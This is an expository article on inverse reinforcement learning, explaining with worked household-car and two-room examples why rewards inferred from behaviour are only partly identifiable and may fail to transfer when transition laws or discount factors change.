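# Whether Rewards Inferred from Behaviour Carry Over to New Situations: Identifiability and Transfer in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

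## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and why would anyone reuse the result?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the behaviour of an agent, such as a driver, a shopper or an animal in a maze, to infer what the agent wants. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and the method assumes that the agent acts to collect a large total. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, works in the opposite direction, from a reward function to behaviour.

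*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it was minimising, and to economists who took up similar questions in the 1970s. Stuart Russell raised the problem for machine learning in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then gave three methods for solving it and named two uses: teaching a machine by demonstration, and finding out what reward a natural system is maximising.

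Economists have long used nearly the same model, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some of the people who need it: a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst with data on redeemed coupons, a health researcher studying how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer watching expert helicopter pilots. Most of them want the reward for a later purpose, such as predicting the response to a new offer or training a new machine, and a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can still fail at that purpose.

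### The decision problem

Suppose a household owns one car and decides once a year whether to keep or replace it. The car's condition, sound or worn, is the *state*. Keeping and replacing are the *actions*, although for simplicity this household always keeps a sound car. The *transition law* gives the probabilities of next year's state. A sound car becomes worn with probability 0.2, a worn car stays worn if kept, and a replacement is sound the following year. The *reward* is 0 for a year with a sound car, −2 for keeping a worn one and −4 for replacing it. The *discount factor* is 0.9, so a reward next year counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now. Together these form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

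A household that looked only at this year's reward would never replace anything, since −2 beats −4. What matters is the value of an action, written Q, which adds to the immediate reward r the discounted value V of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V(s′) over next states s′, weighted by the transition law)

Here s is the state, a the action and γ the discount factor. For a perfect maximiser, V(s) is simply the largest Q available in state s. Real agents are less consistent, so most of the theory assumes a *softmax expert*, which takes better actions more often but not always:

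π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), summing over all actions b

λ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and as λ approaches zero the expert comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest value. The value of a state becomes V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), a smoothed version of the maximum. Solving these equations for the car at temperature 1 gives −8.96 for replacing a worn car and −9.72 for keeping it, so the household replaces it 68% of the time. Halving the temperature while keeping the same gap between the two values would raise that to 82%.

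Kang proves that two different explanations for choosing this way lead to the same formulas, so no record of states and actions could be used to distinguish them. In the economists' explanation, the household always picks the best action, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a tempting offer at the dealer's. If those hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look random in exactly the softmax proportions. Machine learning researchers instead add a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping one's choices spread out. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find this bonus hard to justify as an account of people, who have no obvious reason to care how random their own policy is.

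### Running it backwards

Cao and colleagues define the inverse problem as finding the reward given the policy, the transition law, the discount factor and the temperature. They can treat the policy and the transition law as known because an observer can estimate both from a long enough record. If the observer counts how often the household replaces a worn car and how often a sound car wears out, the frequencies approach the true probabilities as the record grows.

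Even a perfect record of an optimal agent's behaviour reveals very little about its reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. A softmax expert's behaviour reveals more, because the frequency of its second-best choices shows how much worse they are than the best, but it still doesn't determine the reward. The household's reward, for example, consists of three numbers, and its behaviour supplies only one, the 68%.

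### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Behavioural cloning is an easier alternative that fits the policy directly, without inferring a reward. Ng and Russell argue against it on the grounds that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

Suppose the household moves to the coast, where salt air raises the probability that a sound car wears out within the year from 0.2 to 0.6. The household's tastes haven't changed, but a new car no longer stays new for long enough to justify the price. Solving the equations again with the true reward and the new transition law gives the correct replacement rate of 48%, while the cloned policy still predicts 68%. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) reports a test in which a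 cloned policy, moved unaltered into a new environment, could produce "quite meaningless behaviors".

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that econometric models consist of people's decision rules, that people adapt those rules to their circumstances, and that a change in government policy therefore "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" (quoted by Cao and colleagues). The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment was low. Governments that accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment were relying on decisions that people had made under the old inflation policy. Many economists responded to the critique by estimating people's preferences, which a new policy should not change, and using them to predict the new behaviour.

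Rawat and Rust describe a recent application to Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world, and it has varied so little that past data are almost no help in predicting the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the market under other taxes. In the simulation, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. A policy copied from the owners' behaviour could not have produced that forecast. But the forecast depends on the preferences inferred under the old tax remaining valid under the new one, which a simulation cannot check.

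Both halves of the succinctness argument hold only under certain conditions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that whether the reward is the shorter description depends on the task. For a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet, a learned reward carries over to different terrain. For tasks that involve handling objects, it is often hard to say which features of the scene a reward should depend on, and a direct description of the movements may work better.

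Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transition law, will probably make a learned policy unusable but leave the reward as transferable as before. That is plausible for the agent's actual reward, but the reward an algorithm returns may not transfer as well, because it is only one of many that fit the observed behaviour.

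In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared inferred rewards with cloned policies. They generated random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested the results under 1,000 new transition laws. A reward learned in a single environment did slightly worse than a cloned policy. Its worst shortfall against the expert was 0.18 on one collection of problems and 0.24 on another, compared with 0.15 and 0.20 for the cloned policy.

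### Identifiable is not the same as transferable

A reward is *identifiable* to the extent that perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine it. It is *transferable* if acting on it in the target environment, where someone wants to use it, achieves nearly as much of the agent's true reward as acting on the true reward would. Identifiability depends on the source environment, where the behaviour took place, and on the assumed model of choice, while transferability also depends on the target environment.

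Suppose an analyst infers a different reward for the household: −0.72 for a year with a sound car, −1.6 for keeping a worn one and 0 for replacing it. Potential shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state to the reward, turns the true reward into this one. Both rewards produce the same 68% replacement rate in the source environment, so watching the household there would never reveal the mistake. The table shows the share of worn cars the household replaces each year, at temperature 1, as the transition law changes.

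| Chance that a sound car wears out in a year | True reward | Mistaken reward | Copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (source) | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 25% | 65% | 69% | 68% |
| 60% | 48% | 73% | 68% |

At 25%, the mistaken reward transfers well. A household that starts with a worn car and acts on the mistaken reward loses about 0.01 in total value, even though the true reward remains unidentified. At 60%, the loss is 0.66, compared with 0.44 for copying.

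Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the distinction. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under every law in the set, the best policy for that reward is within ε of optimal under the true reward. Exact transfer (ε = 0) to a set of laws that can vary in every direction requires the reward to be identified up to an added constant, which never affects choices. Transfer to laws close to the source requires less, and they give conditions under which demonstrations from a single expert suffice.

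*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of choice, transfer to a different transition law cannot be guaranteed, even if the new law is very similar. This is compatible with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result because the two use different tests. The impossibility proof requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour accept a small loss and consider only a bounded set of candidate rewards. The mistaken reward already fails the stricter test at 25%, because its optimal choice is 69% and the household's is 65%. For most practical purposes, allowing a small loss seems the more useful standard, provided someone can say how small the loss is.

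### What can change between source and target

Transition laws get most of the attention in this literature, but they are only one part of the context in which a reward operates. For the same household:

- The transition law changes when the family moves to the coast and its cars rust faster.
- The discount factor changes when an adviser takes the preferences of this patient family and plans for an impatient one, which gives next year's repair bills less weight.
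- Beliefs change when the family reads that its model's gearbox tends to fail. It may replace the car sooner even if the report is false. Most methods rule such cases out by assuming rational expectations, meaning that what the agent believes about its car is also true.
- Needs change when a relative falls ill and someone has to drive to the hospital every week, so that a breakdown costs far more than it used to.
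- The options on offer change when a car-sharing scheme opens down the road, and the family can now do something that nobody has ever seen it accept or refuse.

Behaviour alone often does not show which of these has happened. A family that starts replacing its cars earlier may have come to distrust them or to need them more, and an analyst who picks the wrong explanation will use the wrong reward in the next environment.

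## Which reward functions fit the same behaviour?

If an observer has watched an agent long enough to know its exact policy and the exact transition law, how much of the reward remains undetermined depends mainly on how consistently the agent chooses. The most consistent agents reveal the least about their rewards.

### A perfectly optimal agent

If the household in the car example can also replace a sound car, again for a reward of −4, the example has two states with the same two actions in each. Keeping a sound car still brings a reward of 0, and keeping a worn one brings −2. A household that maximises reward perfectly will keep every sound car and replace every worn one.

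That behaviour shows very little about how much the household minds paying for a replacement. Solving the equations with a price of −1 or −8 produces the same choices, and the household starts keeping its worn cars only when the price is more negative than about −8.4. Multiplying all four rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, also leaves the choices unchanged, because every plan keeps its place in the ranking.

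The reward of zero everywhere fits too. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with having seen in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer, and they add another useless solution, which pays the agent for the action it takes in each state and pays nothing for the alternatives. (The payment has to be the same in every state. Otherwise the agent might do better by heading for the states that pay most.)

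*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the complete set of solutions for rewards that depend only on the state, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the derivation. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. The observed action is therefore optimal exactly when it leads to a future at least as good as any other action would:

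(average of V(s′) after the observed action) ≥ (average of V(s′) after any other action)

V is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects by following its policy, so each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Any positive multiple of a solution is another solution, and so is the sum of two solutions. Ng and Russell pick from this large set the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but the observed behaviour doesn't favour that reward over the other solutions.

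For rewards that may also depend on the action, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general answer. In the notation used here it amounts to

r(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ × (average of Ψ(s′)) − gap(s, a)

where Ψ can be any function of the state. The gap is zero for the optimal actions and can be any positive number for the others. An observer of a perfect maximiser thus knows that keeping a worn car is worse than replacing it, and has no idea by how much.

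This result assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so any action missing from the record must be suboptimal. Without that assumption, the zero reward would again be a solution. Skalse and colleagues consider the assumption strong but fairly safe. If it is false, the inferred reward may rule out some good actions, but it never makes a bad action optimal.

### A softmax expert

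The behaviour of an agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than a perfect maximiser's does. At temperature 1, a softmax household with these four rewards replaces 3% of its sound cars and 69% of its worn ones. (The second figure is one point higher than the earlier 68% because of the new option.) The household would replace 87% of its worn cars if a replacement cost 1, but only 31% if it cost 8. The perfect maximiser replaces all its worn cars in both cases.

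The zero reward also no longer fits the behaviour, because any constant reward would have this household choose between its two options with equal probability every year. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point against a common belief that inverse reinforcement learning is always hopeless because a constant reward explains all behaviour.

How much does the softmax expert reveal, then? Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and multiplying by the temperature gives

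λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The observer knows the left-hand side. It fixes the differences between the action values in a state, as Rawat and Rust point out, but not their level. If the agent chooses replacing over keeping by 69 to 31, replacing is worth 0.79 more, whether the two values are −9 and −9.79 or 100 and 99.21.

Substituting the definition of Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ × (average of V(s′)) + V(s)

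The observer knows everything on the right except V, the value the household places on being in each state, and could compute the whole reward if given V. The main theorem of Cao and colleagues is that behaviour contains no information about V. For *any* function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function, and substituting v for V in the formula gives that reward.

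That there is at most one such reward follows from the derivation. To see that every v really works, put an arbitrary v into the formula and write V for the value function that the resulting reward actually has. Let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy. Substituting into the definition of V gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ × (average of g(s′))), summing over all actions a

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed exp(γG), where G is the largest discrepancy in any state. In the state where the discrepancy is largest, G ≤ γG. Since γ is less than 1, G cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest discrepancy cannot be negative. So V equals v everywhere, and the reward produces the observed policy.

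Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has k − 1 free numbers per state, since the probabilities in a state must add up to 1, or n(k − 1) in total. This leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n numbers undetermined, one for each state. Each extra action adds n numbers to the reward and n to the policy, so n numbers remain undetermined however many actions there are.

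The household's reward function has four values but only two observed frequencies to determine them, so v for a sound car and v for a worn car remain free. Each row of the table uses a different pair of values for v and gives the only reward function that goes with that pair. All four reward functions lead to the same 3% and 69%.

| v(sound) | v(worn) | Keep sound | Replace sound | Keep worn | Replace worn |
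|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.26 | −8.36 | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| −5.26 | −4.36 | −0.72 | −4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −3.47 | −1.16 | −0.37 |
| 0 | 10 | −1.83 | −3.47 | −0.16 | 9.63 |

The top row is the true reward, and the row below it is the mistaken reward from the earlier example. In the bottom row, the household loves trading in worn cars. It keeps its sound cars partly because it hopes they will wear out, and it sometimes puts off a trade-in because the pleasure will still be available next year. This is an implausible description of a family, but it fits the behaviour as well as the true reward does.

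In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all rewards that explain the same behaviour the *feasible set*. Its size here depends on whether the observer knows the discount factor and the temperature. If the temperature is unknown, the scale of the reward cannot be determined either, because doubling both the temperature and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

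### Potential shaping

The members of the feasible set differ from one another in a way that researchers knew from a different problem. People who train a machine by reinforcement learning often add bonuses for partial progress, and the machine may then learn to collect bonuses instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, looked for bonuses that cannot have this effect. Their solution is to choose a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and to add

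γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′. This is potential shaping. It works because the additions cancel over time. The first year adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each term cancels against one from the year after, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. That number depends on where the agent starts and not on anything it does, so every plan gains or loses the same amount.

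Under potential shaping, a household that receives a bonus for turning a worn car into a sound one must receive a penalty when the car wears out again. Without that penalty, it could repeat the cycle just to collect more bonuses. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs in reward design to additions that do not come from a potential. They also show that, without further knowledge of the environment, shaping and positive rescaling are the only safe changes to a reward function. Any other change may lead the agent to a policy that is poor by the original reward.

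Now take two rewards from the softmax expert's feasible set, r with value function v and r̃ with value function ṽ, and subtract one formula from the other. The log-policy terms cancel. With Φ = v − ṽ, what remains is

r̃(s, a) − r(s, a) = γ × (average of Φ(s′)) − Φ(s)

So all rewards that fit a softmax expert are shaped versions of one another. The mistaken reward in the table, for instance, is the true reward shaped by a potential of 0 for a sound car and −4 for a worn one.

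In this formula the observer averages the potential over next states using the transition law of the source environment. The mistaken reward's −0.72 for keeping a sound car is 0.9 × 0.2 × (−4), where 0.2 is the chance that the car wears out within the year. The reward now includes that chance, which causes no problem until the household moves to a place where cars wear out at a different rate.

If Φ is the same in all states, shaping only adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless in any situation. This accounts for one of the n free numbers and leaves n − 1 that could matter. In the household's case, only one remains, the difference between v for a worn car and v for a sound one.

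### The log of the policy

Setting v to zero in every state reduces the formula to r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), the third row of the table. An analyst can compute this reward by taking logarithms of the observed frequencies, without solving any decision problem. It fits the behaviour perfectly because the value of each state is λ log Σ π(a | s) = λ log 1 = 0. The future is therefore worth the same whatever the agent does, so only the immediate reward affects its choice, and a softmax over λ log π gives back π.

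Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator and use it to warn that a perfect fit is no evidence that the estimated reward is right. The estimate equals the true reward plus the change in discounted value that the action brings about. In the example, the household dislikes paying for a replacement twice as much as it dislikes a year in a worn car. But the log of the policy is higher for replacing the car (−0.37) than for keeping it (−1.16), because it already includes the benefit of having a sound car next year.

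Some established methods come close to this trick. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a large family of algorithms, usually assumes that the probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues compare this with the trajectories of a softmax expert and conclude that it amounts to assuming a constant value function. Many of these methods therefore implicitly treat the demonstrator as someone who never looks ahead. No behaviour could reveal this mistake, because a constant v is one of the choices the theorem allows.

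### Other ways of choosing

The softmax expert discussed so far takes its own future mistakes into account when it evaluates an action. Skalse and colleagues call its behaviour the maximum causal entropy policy and compare it with that of a Boltzmann-rational agent, which uses the same softmax formula but evaluates each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on. Both kinds of behaviour leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward function, which consists of potential shaping plus one further change described below.

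However, feasible sets can differ even when they leave the same freedom. Suppose an analyst treats the household as Boltzmann-rational and knows the true rewards for keeping a car, 0 and −2. The 3% and 69% then imply rewards of −4.2 for replacing a sound car and −5.1 for replacing a worn one, when both should be −4. Knowing the size of the feasible set therefore doesn't help an analyst whose set excludes the true rewards.

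A further change to the reward is possible if it may depend on the next state as well as on the present state and action. The household's reward of 0 for keeping a sound car could be the average of +1 in years when the car stays sound and −4 in years when it wears out, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. The household's decisions depend only on this average, so we cannot infer from its behaviour how the reward is split between the two outcomes. The split makes no difference as long as the environment stays fixed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues missed this part of the ambiguity because they used rewards that do not depend on the next state.

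### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

An observer can also ask people to judge behaviour, commonly by showing them two trajectories and asking which is better. Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited answers of this kind would reveal about the reward function. In their model of noisy answers, people choose by softmax between the two total rewards, so they make more mistakes when the totals are close. The table compares several kinds of data for rewards that depend on state and action, ignoring situations that can never occur.

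| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Actions of an optimal agent | A value for each state and the size of every gap |
| Choice frequencies of a softmax expert | Shaping with any potential |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping, if the potential is equal in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
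| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The scale, and shaping if the potential is equal in all starting states |

Fragments are so informative because they stop early. Over a whole trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for the one for the starting state. A fragment that ends after one year still contains the term for its final state, so that term affects the person's answer. In the extreme case, the observer asks the person to compare a single step with no step. Someone with the household's true reward would prefer a year of keeping a worn car to nothing about 12% of the time, and the observer can recover the reward from this frequency as log(0.12/0.88), or about −2.

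Noisy answers reveal more than error-free ones if the person errs more often when two options are close in value. The error rate then shows how close the options are, as the softmax household's occasional lapses did, whereas error-free answers show only which option is better. The size of the difference matters whenever outcomes are uncertain, because the agent must weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one. Error-free comparisons of fragments therefore do not always suffice to find the best policy, even in the environment the data came from. Choices between lotteries reveal relative sizes without relying on mistakes, since von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such choices fix utilities up to scale and an added constant.

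This result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and on repeating each comparison without limit. In practice, a person who watches a short fragment may well judge it partly by what seems likely to happen next, and to that extent the answers would again mix reward with value.

One kind of data can resolve ambiguity that another leaves. Exact action values would rule out shaping but would not determine how the reward is distributed over next states. Exact total rewards for whole trajectories would determine that distribution, but leave some shaping unresolved. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always narrows the feasible set when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. They add that most of the usual sources are ambiguous in similar ways when the environment is the same, which limits how much combining them helps.

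### States the agent never visits

So far the observer has known the policy in every state, but a real record covers only the states the agent enters. This makes little difference for a softmax expert, because it takes every action with nonzero probability and so eventually visits every state it can reach from its starting state. Only the rewards in unreachable states remain completely unconstrained.

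A perfect maximiser may avoid large parts of its environment, and many different rewards there would fit its behaviour. Suppose a worn car can break down if a household keeps it. A household that replaces every worn car at once never has a breakdown, so it behaves the same way whether the reward for a breakdown is −5 or −5,000. An analyst could even give breakdowns a large positive reward. Skalse and colleagues identify the only restriction, which is that the steps leading out of the visited states may need a lower reward to compensate. In this case, the reward for keeping a worn car would have to be low enough that the household still prefers to replace it.

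A single visit to a state gives little more information about its rewards than no visit at all. Cao and colleagues consider a starting state to which the agent can never return, such as the household's first year with an inherited car of a make that no longer exists. Adding 100 to every reward that year would not change any decision, because the household will leave that state for good whatever it does. An observer can tell from the record which options the household preferred that year, but not whether the year was a good one.

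## Why can a reward that fits in one environment fail in another?

All the rewards in a softmax expert's feasible set produce the same behaviour in the source environment, so picking the wrong one can cause problems only when someone uses it in a different environment. An example with a two-room house shows how this happens.

### Two rooms

An agent stands in a hall with two doors. Action L takes it to room X and action R takes it to room Y. The episode ends after one step in the room. The true reward is 1 for being in X and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is worth 0.9 and R is worth 0, so at temperature 1 the agent picks L with probability exp(0.9)/(exp(0.9) + 1) = 0.711.

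An alternative reward gives 0.9 for choosing L in the hall and nothing in either room. L is again worth 0.9 and R is worth 0, so the agent again picks L with probability 0.711.

Now a builder swaps the doors, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X. Under the true reward, R is the better action and the probability of L falls to 0.289. Under the rival reward, the probability of L is still 0.711, because that reward depends on the door chosen and not on the room behind it. A machine acting on the rival reward would mostly walk into the empty room. On average it would collect 0.26 of discounted true reward, compared with 0.64 for the agent it was meant to serve.

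The reason is that behaviour in the original house fixes only one number. If r(L) and r(R) are the rewards for the two actions, and r(X) and r(Y) the rewards in the two rooms, the observed 0.711 implies

r(L) − r(R) + 0.9 × (r(X) − r(Y)) = 0.9

The true reward satisfies this with r(X) = 1, and the rival with r(L) = 0.9. After the swap, the agent's choice depends on a different combination:

r(L) − r(R) − 0.9 × (r(X) − r(Y))

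This is −0.9 for the true reward and +0.9 for the rival. More demonstrations in the original house would give a more precise estimate of the first combination but no information about the second. Villin and colleagues describe a general pattern in which behaviour in one environment identifies only some combinations of rewards, and the inferred reward transfers only to environments where sufficiently similar combinations matter.

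The rival reward is also the log of the source policy plus a constant. The logarithms of 0.711 and 0.289 are −0.341 and −1.241, and adding 1.241 to both gives 0.9 and 0, which are the rival's values in the hall. When the reward is the log of the policy, the future is worth zero whatever the transition law and discount factor. Acting on it at the original temperature therefore reproduces the source policy everywhere, so an analyst who infers it gets the same result as behavioural cloning with more work.

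Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran into this problem in practice in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a reward to distinguish an expert's moves from an imitator's. In the simplest form of their method, the reward converges to the log of the expert's policy. They report several cases in which this reward "simply encourages mimicking the expert policy" even after the environment has changed.

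### Paying for the action or for the arrival

Potential shaping turns the true reward into the rival if the potential is 1 in room X and 0 everywhere else, including at the end of the episode. Shaping adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward for stepping into X. It adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 to the reward for stepping out of X, which cancels the room's original reward of 1.

We can write the 0.9 for the step into X as a reward for choosing L, as in the rival above, or as a reward for arriving in X, whichever door leads there. The two always coincide in the original house. After the swap, an agent gets the arrival reward by choosing R, so the probability of L is 0.289, which is correct.

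The arrival form carries over because its gains and losses cancel along every path. An agent that enters X receives 0.9 and loses 1 a step later, which discounting reduces to a loss of 0.9. An agent that enters Y neither gains nor loses. They cancel regardless of which action leads to which room, or with what probability.

The action form cancels only if L leads to X. In the altered house, an agent that chooses L receives the 0.9 and never reaches the room where it would lose the 1, while an agent that chooses R loses the 1 without having received anything first. In general, moving an action-based shaped reward to a new transition law adds an error to each action of

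γ × (average of Φ(s′) under the source law − average of Φ(s′) under the target law)

where Φ is the potential. For L the error is 0.9 and for R it is −0.9, which is enough to reverse the agent's preference.

The mistaken reward in the car example failed on the coast for this reason. It included a penalty of 0.72 for each year the household kept a sound car, which is 3.6 multiplied by the 20% chance that the car would wear out. A penalty of 3.6 only in years when a car actually wears out fits the original behaviour equally well, and it gives the correct replacement rate of 48% on the coast, where the chance of wearing out is 60%.

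*Policy invariance under reward transformations* originally defined shaping on transitions, so its guarantee holds in every environment with the same discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a converse: if two rewards agree on every choice between lotteries over paths, including lotteries that no policy could produce, they can differ only by this kind of shaping and positive rescaling.

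An observer could not tell from the original house which form is right. The agent never goes through L and arrives in Y, so no behaviour depends on the reward for that step. This would still be true if the doors were unreliable. If L led to X only 90% of the time, the arrival form would give a reward of 0.9 on each successful attempt, and the action form would give 0.81 on every attempt. Both average 0.81 per attempt, and behaviour depends only on the average.

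An analyst can unknowingly determine whether an inferred reward carries over by choosing which variables it depends on. Many methods look for a reward that depends only on the state and the action, so it cannot depend directly on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that if each action has a certain outcome, a reward of this type can absorb any shaping, because the state and action together determine the next state. They also warn that leaving out the next state when inferring a reward assumes that the agent's actual reward does not depend on it.

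### A different discount factor

The arrival form also has a weakness. Suppose the doors are back as they were, but choosing R also brings 0.7 immediately under both the true reward and the rivals. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is worth 0.9 and R is worth 0.7, and all the rewards give L a probability of 0.55.

If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the reward of 1 in room X is worth only 0.5 to an agent in the hall. Under the true reward, R is now better than L, and the probability of L falls to 0.45. The arrival form gives its 0.9 immediately, so the lower discount factor doesn't affect it, and the probability of L stays at 0.55.

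| Probability of choosing L | True reward | Paid for the action | Paid on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original house | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Doors swapped | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Original doors, 0.7 for R, discount 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Original doors, 0.7 for R, discount 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Shaping adds rewards that cancel out at the discount factor used to calculate them, but may not at another. Suppose the agent gains 0.9 on entering room X and loses 1 a step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 0.9 on entry, so the two cancel. At a discount factor of 0.5, the loss is worth only 0.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.4 and makes room X look better than it is. Writing the reward on transitions doesn't help, because the shaping reward still includes the old discount factor.

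### What Skalse and Abate proved

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that these failures are general. If the target environment has a different transition law or discount factor, even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies there as the true reward. This holds for perfect maximisers, softmax experts and Boltzmann-rational agents. This limit is a problem for economists who, as Rawat and Rust explain, use inferred preferences to predict the effects of unprecedented changes.

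For transition laws, the proof uses an earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues about rewards that may depend on the next state. If some actions have different consequences in the source and target, then for any choice of average immediate rewards for those actions in the target, there is a reward function that produces them and fits the source behaviour perfectly.

Suppose door L is unreliable. It leads to X with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.89 in the target, and otherwise to Y, while R always leads to Y. Suppose also that an altered reward adds 50 to the true reward whenever L leads to X and subtracts 450 whenever L leads to Y. In the source these changes average out, since 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 450 = 0, so behaviour there stays the same. In the target they average 0.89 × 50 − 0.11 × 450 = −5. An agent with the true reward would choose L 69% of the time in both houses, but with the altered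 reward it would choose L less than 2% of the time in the target.

The numbers 50 and −450 come from solving two equations, one for the average in the source and one for the average in the target. A solution always exists, because two different sets of probabilities that each add up to 1 cannot be multiples of each other. A reward that fits in the source can therefore fail in the target even if the odds differ only slightly, for one action in one state. Skalse and colleagues mention a common case of this kind of difference, in which a reward is learned in a simulation and then used in the real world.

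*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the result with an agent moving on a grid. In the source environment the grid is slippery, so an agent that steps right is equally likely to land directly right, to the upper right or to the lower right, and the other directions work the same way. In the target environment, the agent always lands where it intended. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any landing on the right and −1 for any landing on the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for landing on either right diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. In the source, both rewards average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. In the target, the first reward leads the agent to step right and the second leads it to step left.

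These examples require a reward that can vary with the next state. If an analyst knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action, the inferred reward can differ from the true one only by shaping. Shaping can still reverse a preference, as in the example of the swapped doors, but it cannot give the actions arbitrary values.

The result for discount factors relies only on shaping, so it also holds for transition-based rewards. Its only condition is that the agent's action must affect what happens next in at least one state. Otherwise the agent never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, so its discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

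Given that condition, Skalse and Abate show that two policies must differ in how often they enter some state, counting early entries more than late ones. Room X is such a state. Giving it a potential Φ changes the value of each policy under the new discount factor by a constant plus

Φ × (old discount factor − new discount factor) × (discounted number of entries)

The policies enter the state at different rates, so they gain or lose different amounts, and a large enough Φ will make the wrong policy score highest. Even lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 can be enough. In the original house without the 0.7 for R, R is worth 0. A potential of −100 on room X gives a reward of −90 for arriving there and 101 for being there. At 0.9, L is worth −90 + 90.9 = 0.9. At 0.89 it is worth −0.11, which makes R the better choice, although L's true value has only fallen to 0.89.

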